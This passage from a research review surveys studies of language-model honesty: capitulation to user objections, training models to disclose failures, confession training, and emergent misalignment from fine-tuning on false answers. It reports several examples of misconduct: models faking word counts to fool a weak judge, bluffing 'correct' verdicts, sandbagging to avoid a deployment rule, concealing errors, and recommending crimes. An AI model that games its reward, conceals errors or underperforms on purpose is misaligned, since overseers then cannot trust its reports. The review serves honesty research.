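so it should keep its answer. With its first choice hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as it should have. In this example, that would take it to about 37%, and the model would switch. Advice that agreed with Gemma had close to the right effect. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information at all, yet Gemma usually switched to that adviser's answer if its own confidence was below 77%.

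In an ordinary conversation, a model's context includes both its own answer and the objection, so the two biases partly cancel. Gemma still changed 39% of its choices in this condition, compared with 85% when its choice was hidden.

### How training changes capitulation

Post-training can make a model both more confident and more likely to give in when challenged. Yao and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints from five families of open models on multiple-choice questions. They measured firmness, a form of internal confidence, as the gap in log-probability between the model's top two options. Post-training made this gap two to twenty times as large, usually with little change in accuracy.

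They then replied to right answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers, giving up at most 20% at nearly every level of firmness. The finished models gave up more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones. Within each model, firmer answers were more likely to survive this objection. Firmness helped much less when the user named an alternative. OLMo 2, for example, then gave up all of its firmest right answers.

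The effect of training on capitulation depends on the test, though. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 training lineages in 10 model families. They usually found capitulation before post-training, and post-training then raised it in some lineages and lowered it in others. In their test, the answer being challenged was a verdict on a moral question that they had written themselves, not one the model had produced. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, challenged the models' own answers with increasingly forceful rebuttals. Three base models switched from right answers to wrong ones 59% to 78% of the time, and their finished versions did so 43% to 68% of the time. Preference tuning lowered the rate in two of the three families, so it can't be the only source of capitulation, even if raters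 do reward agreement.

### Does a surer model double down more?

Within a single model, answers that sound more confident tend to last longer. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that answers with more hedging before any challenge were more likely to change afterwards. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), lower initial stated confidence predicted that a model would give in to persuasion. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found, by Tran's account, that stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right.

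Doubling down, however, means defending a wrong answer. A general link between confidence and persistence could come mostly from right answers, if models are both more confident in them and better able to defend them. The best test would raise the same objection to confident and hesitant wrong answers and compare the responses. Yang and Jia's results on uncertainty are the closest substitute. They show almost no link, but they concern internal confidence and unprompted retraction.

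It is also unclear whether expressing confidence makes a model more likely to keep its answer when challenged. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, asking models for a confidence score made them easier to persuade in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset tested, but this doesn't show how a higher score would affect persuasion. The comparison by Yao and colleagues suggests that training can raise a model's internal confidence without making it more stubborn in conversation, since the same training also increased capitulation.

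No training study described so far changed expressed confidence and then challenged the model's answers. Two of the models that Leng and colleagues trained would suit such a test because they had nearly the same accuracy and differed mainly in expressed confidence. Researchers could challenge right and wrong answers from both models and count how often each model defended or retracted each kind. If the more confident model defended more of its wrong answers but no more of its right ones, that would be good evidence that training a model to sound confident makes it defend its errors. If it defended more of both, the training would have made it more resistant to challenges in general. The same test would show whether training a model to see itself as incapable makes it better at admitting errors or just more likely to retract any answer, right or wrong.

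## Training models to report their own failures

Users can only challenge an answer if they suspect it is wrong, so developers want models to report their own failures. Several groups have trained models to do this. Their studies measure whether the models admit errors, but few also measure fabrication or expressed confidence.

### Twenty runs of the same training

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the habit of reporting failure when later training doesn't reward it. Their main task was Countdown, in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 865 correct solutions and 135 failure reports. To make each report, they gave a model a target it couldn't reach, stopped its search after at least eight attempts and added a short closing statement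 that the model had failed.

They then ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness, and repeated this 20 times with different random seeds. The table shows the range across runs for this and four other settings. Disclosure is the share of failed attempts that the model acknowledged as failures.

| Model and task | Runs | Disclosure | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 25.7%–90.3% | 34.0%–49.0% |
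| OLMo 2 1B, Countdown | 20 | 7%–90% | 38%–49% |
| Qwen 1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0%–99% | 46%–61% |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 19 | 0%–77% | 15%–56% |
| Qwen 32B, Countdown | 8 | 17%–100% | 30%–62% |

The 32B model had no training on failure reports and disclosed failures because it was prompted to. When the 1.5B model didn't disclose a failure on Countdown, it either gave a wrong answer without comment or claimed that the answer was right. These false claims of success made up 9% to 28% of failures, depending on the run.

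Average disclosure on the main task fell only slightly, from 67.7% before reinforcement learning to 62.8% afterwards. Disclosure ended above the starting level in ten runs and below it in ten, whereas it should have fallen in most runs if rewarding right answers taught models to hide their failures. Disclosure was also almost uncorrelated with the solve rate across runs (−0.03), although with only 20 runs a moderate correlation could have gone unnoticed. The reward seems not to have constrained disclosure, which is evidence against a close link between them.

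The results for abstention were different in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, where all four models declined to answer less often after correctness-only training. One likely reason is that a model that declines gives up a chance of reward, whereas a model that admits failure has already made its attempt.

The reward could still discourage admissions of failure indirectly. Under GRPO, when other responses in the group succeed, a failure report loses probability along with the failed attempt that contains it. Feng and colleagues found this pressure in all 517 relevant groups. Removing it did not eliminate the spread between runs and lowered the solve rate by about 6 percentage points.

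The small average change may not last. Three of the 1.5B runs continued to 600 steps, and their disclosure fell to 4%, 0% and 0%. Those figures come from the main measure, which searches for phrases such as "unable to find". Under the broadest alternative measure, disclosure in the same runs was 10% to 22%. Final disclosure in five 7B runs ranged from 0% to 92%.

### Rounding errors and restarts

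Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Feng and colleagues used this to make very small changes to training. In six runs with the same seed and data, they changed only how the computer divided each batch of 32 responses for processing. The calculation was mathematically the same, but disclosure ended between 18.6% and 84.8%, while the solve rate stayed between 32.7% and 46.3%. Repeating a run with identical settings reproduced it exactly.

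The runs can also diverge late in training. The researchers saved the complete state of a run at step 150 and continued it ten times, changing only the random sampling of later responses. In the most variable of eight such tests, the final disclosure rate ranged from 11% to 88% across the ten continuations. The spread was usually smaller, with a median standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

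A neutral phrase was just as unstable. In one version of the fine-tuning, half of the examples included "Thanks for the question", with no rule for when to use it. After reinforcement learning, the phrase appeared in 0% to 90% of responses, depending on the run. The researchers then ended every prompt with "Marker: A" or "Marker: B" and included the phrase only in examples with A. In 19 of the 20 runs, the model followed this rule perfectly at step 300. The reward did not depend on the phrase in either version, so the difference came from how clearly the fine-tuning had specified when to use it.

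This instability isn't universal. Small tests with models from the Gemma and Phi families did not show the same large spread.

### From a failed attempt to an admission

To admit a failure, a model must check its answer, use the result of that check, begin a report and complete it. Feng and colleagues found that the step where models tended to fail depended on the task. In number-grid puzzles, models mostly failed to check their answers until the fine-tuning included examples of checking.

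In Countdown, the models nearly always reached a point where a report could begin, but they differed in what they wrote next. The fine-tuning examples began each report with a new paragraph, so the researchers cut responses off after the last attempt, inserted a paragraph break, and let the models continue. In one comparison at step 300, this raised the average admission rate from 71% to 83% and more than halved the spread between runs. Restarting from the same point without the break raised the rate to 76%.

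In this format, adding a message that a checker had found the attempt incorrect made no clear further difference, but supplying the first two words of the report raised admissions by another 14 percentage points. This doesn't establish that models that didn't report a failure had already detected it, because an inserted message may not have the same effect as a model's own detection of an error.

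### The cost of keeping the habit

To make disclosure more consistent, Feng and colleagues added a penalty for drifting away from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. They call this reference anchoring, and they applied it only to failed responses in the correct format. For each token, let $r$ be the logarithm of the starting model's probability divided by the current model's probability. The penalty is proportional to

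$$e^{r} - r - 1$$

which is zero when the two probabilities match. It is about 0.31 if the current model has halved the token's probability and 0.19 if it has doubled it.

| Setting | Spread of disclosure without anchoring | With anchoring | Change in solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 18.9 points | 8.9 points | −6.0 points |
| Qwen 1.5B, shortest path | about 35 points | about 30% of that | −8.3 points |
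| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 28.1 points | 9.0 points | +6.9 points |

The spread is the standard deviation across runs. Part of the improvement on the first task came from slower learning, since the unanchored runs had a spread of only 13.9 points at a similar solve rate.

Anchoring did not raise average disclosure much in the 1.5B Countdown runs, but in the 7B runs disclosure averaged 80% with anchoring and 32% without. Feng and colleagues say that anchoring mainly preserved the 7B model's original behaviour, which implies that reinforcement learning without anchoring had weakened that behaviour. The finding that average disclosure barely fell in the 1.5B model therefore can't be assumed to hold for the 7B model.

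Anchoring only the 16 tokens around the start of the report did not noticeably reduce the spread. Anchoring the failed reasoning that came before the report worked about as well as anchoring the whole response. The model also learns to solve the problems through this reasoning, which may be why anchoring lowered the solve rate in the smaller model.

### When the reward pays for a false verdict

*Honesty Is a Race* shows what can happen when the reward favours a false report. In its programming task, a model judges whether a Python function is correct. The verdict "correct" always earns points, whether or not it is true, but "buggy" earns points only if the model also supplies an input on which the function fails. A model that finds such inputs too rarely therefore earns more points by bluffing that a function is correct.

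In one set of the paper's logic-programming experiments, honesty fell sharply, but a probe trained before the reinforcement learning could still recover the right answer from the model's activations. This looks more like concealment than confusion, although a probe can't establish that the model was using the information.

Raising the reward for an honest verdict helps only up to a point. When the expected reward for the honest verdict was three times that for bluffing, two programming models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A developer who rewards a model for admitting failures could likewise get false admissions.

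### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward admissions without penalising the misconduct they reveal. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit objectives that its answer should have met, states whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

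A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. The score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats on a test keeps any reward it gained by cheating and earns more by admitting it. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI trained on confessions in 25% of cases and on ordinary tasks in the rest, using separate examples for each.

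OpenAI tested the model in situations designed to provoke misconduct, including fabrication. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of responses. This is a share of all responses, so the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. If it did so in 10% of responses, it would have failed to confess 44% of its violations.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model confessed to at least half of its violations in 11 of 12 evaluations. The results for the five evaluations that tested for hallucination were as follows.

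| Main answer | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

The model reported about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also reported a hallucination in about a fifth of the responses that had none. About 78% of its reports were correct. These percentages are approximate because the four figures behind them add up to only 95.3%.

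The high rate of false confessions suggests that the model sometimes confessed because it was uncertain, without having found a specific error. These confessions could still help users as warnings of uncertainty, though they come late.

### A judge that couldn't count

A model that learns to fool the judge of its answers might also learn to fool the judge of its confessions. To test this, OpenAI used the same weak model to judge both. One task was to write a letter that alternated between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence whether or not it had 12 words.

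As training continued, the judge caught fewer of the failed answers, but the model's confessions became more accurate, and it eventually reported nearly all of its failures.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses expected rewards to explain why a model might cheat on a task and then admit it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating, so cheating is the better strategy. If a lie in the confession would also fool the judge half the time, an honest admission earns more reward as long as it convinces the judge more often than that. It should usually be easier to defend, because the model can point to the exact place where it cheated and the judge has only one thing to check.

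This argument depends on the judge and the task. If a judge accepted most denials and rejected most admissions, the same reward would teach a model to lie. The test also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from confession training. Learning to cheat might by itself have made the model better at recognising cheating, and neither of OpenAI's accounts includes a run in which a model learned the same cheat without confession training.

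### Confusion and concealment

OpenAI found that almost all missed violations came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't detect its own mistake. This fits the argument about expected rewards. A model that deliberately wrote a false word count has information about what it did and can cite it in the confession. If the model miscounted by accident, it has nothing to cite, and a report that it followed the instructions is honest in the narrow sense that it matches the information the model has.

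More confession training won't necessarily fix reports that are sincere but mistaken. OpenAI's judge has no labels showing whether an answer broke the rules, so it may accept such a report unless it or the model finds the error. Yang and Jia found the same problem in their study of retraction, where models mostly kept wrong answers that they internally represented as true.

Confessions are therefore probably better at exposing known rule-breaking than sincere factual errors. Fabrication falls in between, because the model may have some sign that it is guessing.

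### What better confessions show about honesty

Better confessions don't necessarily mean that a model has become more honest. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer training run. Training made little difference when no misconduct had occurred. In cases with misconduct, the main change was that the model more often said it had failed an objective because of the misconduct, instead of saying it was unsure whether the misconduct had happened.

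A model can be unsure without lying, so the change could reflect more careful checking or a better understanding of what the report should contain. Confessions also appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Inspection showed that the model had usually admitted to giving wrong answers but hadn't said it did so to avoid a rule against deploying models that scored above 50%.

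A stronger test of honesty would use situations where the model lies in its confession before training. OpenAI's evaluations put pressure on the main answer rather than the confession. Similarly, if a model already admits an error in every training example, further training on those examples would do little to change how it behaves when it would otherwise lie.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested concealment. It fine-tuned models on 770 examples to admit factual errors, then gave them hidden objectives through the system prompt. When questioned, the trained models revealed the objectives almost every time, even when the prompt told them not to. Methods without this training had almost no success. This is good evidence that admitting factual errors can carry over to a different kind of disclosure, though an objective in the system prompt is easier to report than one that a model acquired in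 training.

Some models also confess to behaviour that nobody trained into them. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to each of four such traits, including inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's confessions may have been true, since an ordinary language model may well invent citations without special training. Still, tests of confession, like tests of retraction, need to include cases where nothing went wrong.

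### Leaving the main answer unchanged

Feng and colleagues provide the best evidence that error admission can change without a matching change in fabrication. The share of failures the model admitted varied by 65 percentage points across their main runs, while the share of problems it solved varied by 15. The model was wrong about equally often in runs where it admitted most failures and runs where it admitted few. However, admitting failure within an answer also makes that answer sound less confident, so these runs don't separate error admission from expressed confidence.

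Confessions could separate changes in how a model reports failures from changes in its main answers, because the admission comes in a second output. OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it, so a lower fabrication rate is not the aim. Its announcement mentions a control model trained without confessions but doesn't say how that model's main answers compared with those of the model trained to confess. Rewarding the two outputs separately doesn't by itself guarantee that the main answers stay the same, because the same parameters produce both.

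*Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this problem by limiting the training for honest reports to an adapter, a small set of added parameters. The adapter is off while the model writes its main answer and on when it reviews that answer, so the training can't change the main answer's content, accuracy or expressed confidence.

When the reporter and the assistant share parameters, training one can affect the other. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to take on a separate "observer" role and answer questions about its own behaviour as the assistant. The researchers checked the training answers against what the assistant did, and used further training to keep the assistant close to its original behaviour.

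The observer achieved an average AUROC of 0.907 at distinguishing transcripts with misconduct, such as sycophancy and cheating on tests, from those without it, compared with 0.864 for general honesty training. The researchers trained only the observer to give these reports, but the assistant also improved: its AUROC when questioned directly rose from 0.776 to 0.892.

The assistant's answers had also shifted somewhat, which could have made misconduct easier to detect. This is probably not the main explanation, because an outside model that read only the transcripts improved much less, from 0.828 to 0.848. The ability to report misconduct may have carried over to the assistant. The study did not measure fabrication or expressed confidence on ordinary factual questions.

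A developer can therefore use a removable adapter to make a model admit errors more often without changing its main answer. With shared parameters, training can probably increase admission without changing fabrication much, but none of these studies measured whether confidence in the main answer stays the same.

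## Fine-tuning on false answers stated with confidence

Researchers have also fine-tuned models on false answers that contain no hedge or correction. This is nearly the reverse of confession training, which teaches a model to report its own false answers. As expected, the fine-tuned models give more false answers on the subjects they were trained on. Some also start to lie about unrelated subjects or recommend crimes, although nobody trained them to.

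### Emergent misalignment

Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model then praised dictators. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

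OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) replaced the insecure code with bad advice. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, car maintenance and mathematics, then gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones were more technical and plausible.

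Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either subtly or obviously wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. After training on wrong car-maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones, but this may be due to the grading. The researchers counted absurd or satirical replies as incoherent and replaced them with new samples, and models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more of these replies.

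In datasets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it took 75% insecure examples. The misalignment was easy to reverse. After 35 steps of training on secure code, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. The paper gives the number of examples needed for this reversal as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Some other bad behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

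The misalignment score in these experiments counts malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. It does not measure expressed confidence, fabrication, abstention or error admission, so other tests are needed to show whether false training answers also make a model less honest.

### Finding a trait in a model's activations

Some of those tests use persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activation space that corresponds to a trait. Researchers find it by comparing the model's activations on responses that show the trait with its activations on responses that don't.

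*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* shows how such a procedure can work for honesty. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios in which Llama-3.3-70B had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asked about it. One version of the prompt told the model to report the failure truthfully, and an otherwise identical version told it to deflect. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each response to get a vector $\mathbf{e}$, and then fitted a classifier to tell the honest responses from the dishonest ones:

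$$P(\text{honest}\mid \mathbf{e}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e} + b), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{v}} = \frac{\mathbf{w}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}$$

Here $\sigma$ converts the score into a probability, and $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ is the honesty direction. The projection $\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ gives the position of any activation $\mathbf{h}$ along this direction. Subtracting the average dishonest activation from the average honest one gives nearly the same direction.

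According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Chen and colleagues found that the further fine-tuning moved a model along the persona vector for a trait, the more strongly the model expressed that trait. They also found that training on mathematics problems with invalid solutions made a model more inclined towards evil. They proposed projecting training data onto persona vectors to flag suspicious datasets before training.

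### Lying under pressure

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested honesty with MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. They fine-tuned three open models on correct, subtly wrong or severely wrong answers, mostly taken from Chen and colleagues. The table gives the honesty scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the "provided facts" part of MASK, where the prompt supplies the relevant facts. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 58.8%.

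| Training data | Correct answers | Subtly wrong | Severely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 43.1% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Mathematics | 62.8% | 38.3% | 36.5% |
| Medicine | 74.5% | 32.1% | 32.5% |
| Finance | 64.2% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| Law | 65.7% | 26.6% | 16.8% |

In every subject except code, the model trained on wrong answers scored 24 to 49 points lower than the one trained on correct answers. With code, it scored 10 points higher.

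Results on two other parts of MASK were less consistent. On requests for disinformation, the model trained on correct medical answers scored 85.6%, and the models trained on wrong ones scored about 98%, possibly because more of their replies were evasive or inconsistent, which MASK's original score does not penalise. On questions about statistics, the score fell from 50% to 9–15% after training on correct answers and to 2–9% after training on wrong ones, so most of the drop came from fine-tuning in general.

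Hu and colleagues also mixed bad medical advice into 10,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on provided facts were as follows.

| Bad advice added | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty score | 62.8% | 50.4% | 43.1% | 44.2% | 39.4% | 33.9% | 35.8% |

The paper's headline finding is that honesty falls by more than 20% when 1% of the fine-tuning data is bad. This is a relative drop for Qwen2.5-7B, which lost a quarter of its original score. With the same share of bad data, Llama scored slightly above the 47.8% it had before any fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on the ordinary examples alone raised its score to 62.8%, so about 100 pieces of bad advice seem to have lowered it by 12 percentage points. The models' general knowledge and mathematics scores stayed about the same, so a loss of ability is unlikely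 to explain the change.

Hu and colleagues also asked the models unanswerable questions, making theirs one of the few studies of emergent misalignment to test abstention. They report that training on wrong answers made the models much less likely to abstain. Training on data where every question gets an answer could have a similar effect even if all the answers were true, so the fair comparison is with models trained on correct answers to the same questions.

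In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the same laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on four larger open models. Subtle errors often did about as much harm as severe ones. When bad medical advice made up only 1% of the mixture, the rate of dishonesty on provided facts was about 30 points higher than before fine-tuning in Qwen3-235B and about 24 points higher in Seed-OSS-36B. Some of this increase could come from the ordinary examples in the mixture, because the baseline is the model before any fine-tuning.

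The effect was smaller in a 70-billion-parameter model. *Activation Steering* tested a version of Llama-3.3-70B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which had a MASK honesty score of 46.2%, compared with 56.3% for the original model. Pushing the fine-tuned model's activations along an honesty direction extracted from the original raised its score to 79.4%, so the direction evidently remained usable after fine-tuning. But the same push also raised the original model's score, so this result doesn't show that fine-tuning had moved the model along that direction.

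### Five levels of wrongness

Bad medical and financial advice is both false and harmful, so either property could explain why training on it misaligns a model. To separate the two, *Knowingly Wrong* used training data with harmless falsehoods about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports.

The researchers prompted a model to answer questions incorrectly, then had it rewrite each answer three times to be more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated every answer for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. A mathematics solution might have only a careless slip at the lowest level but was nonsense at the highest. When the question was where to see the Eiffel Tower, one low-level answer was Madrid, and one top-level answer was that the tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B separately on the questions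 and answers from each level, without the instructions to be wrong.

Training on the mildest mathematics errors led to misaligned answers on 4% of unrelated questions, compared with more than 60% for the worst errors. Worse errors led to more misalignment in all four subjects. The less the model believed the training answers beforehand, the more misaligned it became, with correlations above 0.8 on Betley and colleagues' questions and above 0.7 on a second set. General knowledge scores hardly changed, apart from a small drop after some of the trivia training.

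These correlations don't establish that disbelief causes misalignment. Answers that are harder to believe are also more absurd, and a model might treat an absurd answer as a joke or sabotage. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues found that worse errors consistently did more harm. The studies may cover different ranges of severity, since the lowest level in *Knowingly Wrong* includes solutions that are almost right, while even subtly wrong health advice can be dangerous.

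The researchers measured changes in traits by asking each fine-tuned model 50 neutral questions and projecting its activations onto eight persona vectors. The largest shifts were towards dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), and they grew as the training answers became more wrong. Overconfidence and dishonesty seem to increase together in the models' activations, but the study did not check whether the models used fewer hedges or stated higher confidence percentages.

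The experiment also doesn't show that sounding confident causes the harm. The prompts used to generate the false training answers banned hedging, but so did the prompts for the correct answers used as controls. In the paper's later experiments on single facts, models trained on equally confident true statements gave concerning answers at the same rate as before training, so a confident tone alone did not misalign them. Such a tone may still make false answers more harmful. Training one model on confident false answers and another on the same answers with hedges could test this.

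### A false fact the model still disbelieves

Developers rarely train a model on nonsense, but they do update individual facts. *Knowingly Wrong* therefore took 12 facts that Qwen3.6-27B had already learned, such as that Britain voted to leave the European Union, and trained the model on the opposite of each. The researchers made two datasets of false claims for each fact.

The prompt for the "instructed-false" answers described a model that answers questions on the topic incorrectly, based on a stated false claim, and never acknowledges that the claim is false. The prompt for the "immersive-false" answers described a world in which the claim was true, along with its consequences, and told the model that it knew the claim was true. The researchers again removed the prompts before training. Training on either dataset taught the model to assert the same falsehood.

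They then measured how much of the model's original belief remained. A truthfulness probe scored statements of the true fact and of the false one. The surviving belief in the true fact is

$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\text{mean score of true statements} - \text{mean score of false statements}}{\text{standard deviation on unrelated prompts}}$$

A large positive value means the model still represents the true fact as more likely, even though it now asserts the false one. A negative value means it represents the false fact as more likely.

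For the instructed-false models, surviving belief correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on Betley and colleagues' questions and at 0.77 on the second set. The 0.96 figure seems to exclude the fact about Pluto, where the model was more misaligned than its surviving belief would predict. Each remaining fact contributes only one data point, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the relationship is clearly strong.

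The coherent story did less harm than the bare instruction on both sets of questions for 11 of the 12 facts. For the other, a fact about mitochondria, the two did equal harm on the second set. The story probably did less harm because it gives the model something it can come to believe. If Britain never left the EU, its citizens can still work freely in France, and the answers about travel, trade and politics all fit together. Most of the immersive-false models ended up with a surviving belief below zero, so they were no longer contradicting themselves when they stated the false fact.

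But belief can't be the whole explanation. Immersive-false models were usually less misaligned than instructed-false models with the same surviving belief. The researchers changed belief only indirectly, through the wording of the training data, which may have affected the models in other ways. A more direct test would keep the data fixed and steer the model's belief during training, much as Yang and Jia steered belief to control retraction.

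The two sets of experiments are also hard to reconcile. After training on the five levels of wrongness, the models gave wrong answers to open questions but still assigned more probability to the true answer in a multiple-choice test. The researchers take this as a sign of internal conflict, but the models might also have done well on the test because their training covered only open questions. The conflict explanation also fits poorly with the truthfulness probe, which became worse at distinguishing the trained falsehoods from the truth as wrongness and misalignment increased. In the experiments on single facts, by contrast, misalignment was highest when the probe still clearly favoured the truth.

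### Why screening the data failed

A filter for harmful text will miss the main danger if that danger is a model asserting what it disbelieves. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.2%, but both flagged 76% to 99% of the answers in datasets of bad medical and financial advice.

Persona vectors did better at detecting falsehood but not at predicting harm. Both kinds of false dataset projected further towards hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness than matched true datasets. The two kinds had similar projections on average, even though the instructed-false data did more damage. Sycophancy was the only trait that separated them on each of the seven facts tested this way, and that difference may just reflect the compliant tone of answers written under an instruction to assert a claim without qualification.

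The same problem appeared with the five levels of wrongness. The dishonesty projection generally rose with wrongness within each subject, but its correlation with later misalignment across all 20 datasets was only 0.05, compared with 0.55 for overconfidence and 0.78 for machiavellianism. Because the subjects start from different baselines, a developer could not use a single cutoff to reject datasets.

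*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on the evaluation prompts, recorded before fine-tuning, could predict its detailed alignment scores afterwards. This helps identify where a model will misbehave, which is a different problem from deciding which training data to avoid.

### Stating disbelieved claims or playing a character

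One interpretation of these results is that a model trained to say things it believes are false learns to do this in general. This would be dishonesty in the narrow sense, and it fits the MASK results.

The other interpretation is that the model takes on the character of someone who would write such answers. Carelessness would explain more factual errors but not more lies, so the character would also have to be dishonest or malicious. Pretraining text contains plenty of examples of such characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the directions for evil and sycophancy changed the most early in pretraining and continued to be refined throughout.

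Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence that the fine-tuned model takes on a character. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Increasing its activation made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it made the misaligned versions behave better. The feature was also noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero.

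They also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. The training only scored the model's own answers and gave it no bad answers to copy. The model still became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

Nadaf tested the character interpretation by intervening during training. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical responses under two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the responses were the same, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. This difference was similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing the shared directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to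 the original model's activations produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

This is strong causal evidence that these directions matter, but it comes from one model. Removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have stayed aligned because it never learned to give the bad advice, rather than because it learned to give it without taking on the character.

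The surviving-belief results don't settle the question, because both readings predict them. A model can judge whether a speaker is careless or dishonest only by its own beliefs, so a speaker who gives a false answer will seem careless or dishonest only if the model disbelieves that answer. The security-course experiment seems to favour the character reading, because the code was equally insecure but written for an innocent purpose. However, Nadaf did not reproduce the experiment's result. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of his model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

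The two readings are also compatible, since the character a model adopts could be one that says what it disbelieves. They lead to different predictions when the speaker has a good reason to say something false, as an actor or the host of a bluffing game does. If training on false answers did as much harm with this context as without it, the problem would probably be stating disbelieved claims. The character would be the better explanation if the context removed the harm.

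### Do the bad traits rise together?

Deception, fabrication and sycophancy should tend to rise together if one character caused all of these changes, and sometimes they do. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and found increases on all six of their tests. Deception rose by 23.1 percentage points and untruthful answers on TruthfulQA by 19.5.

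But the traits don't always rise by similar amounts. Wang and colleagues found that increasing the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't lead to more factual errors. Increasing a feature associated with sarcasm and satire led to more factual errors. Models trained on insecure code were less likely to give incorrect answers than models trained on bad advice. There may be several related characters, each with a different mix of faults.

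Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could score very differently on individual behaviours, so a high overall rate is weak evidence that a model fabricates more. The hallucination score excludes refusals, so changes in abstention appear only in the separate refusal rate. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

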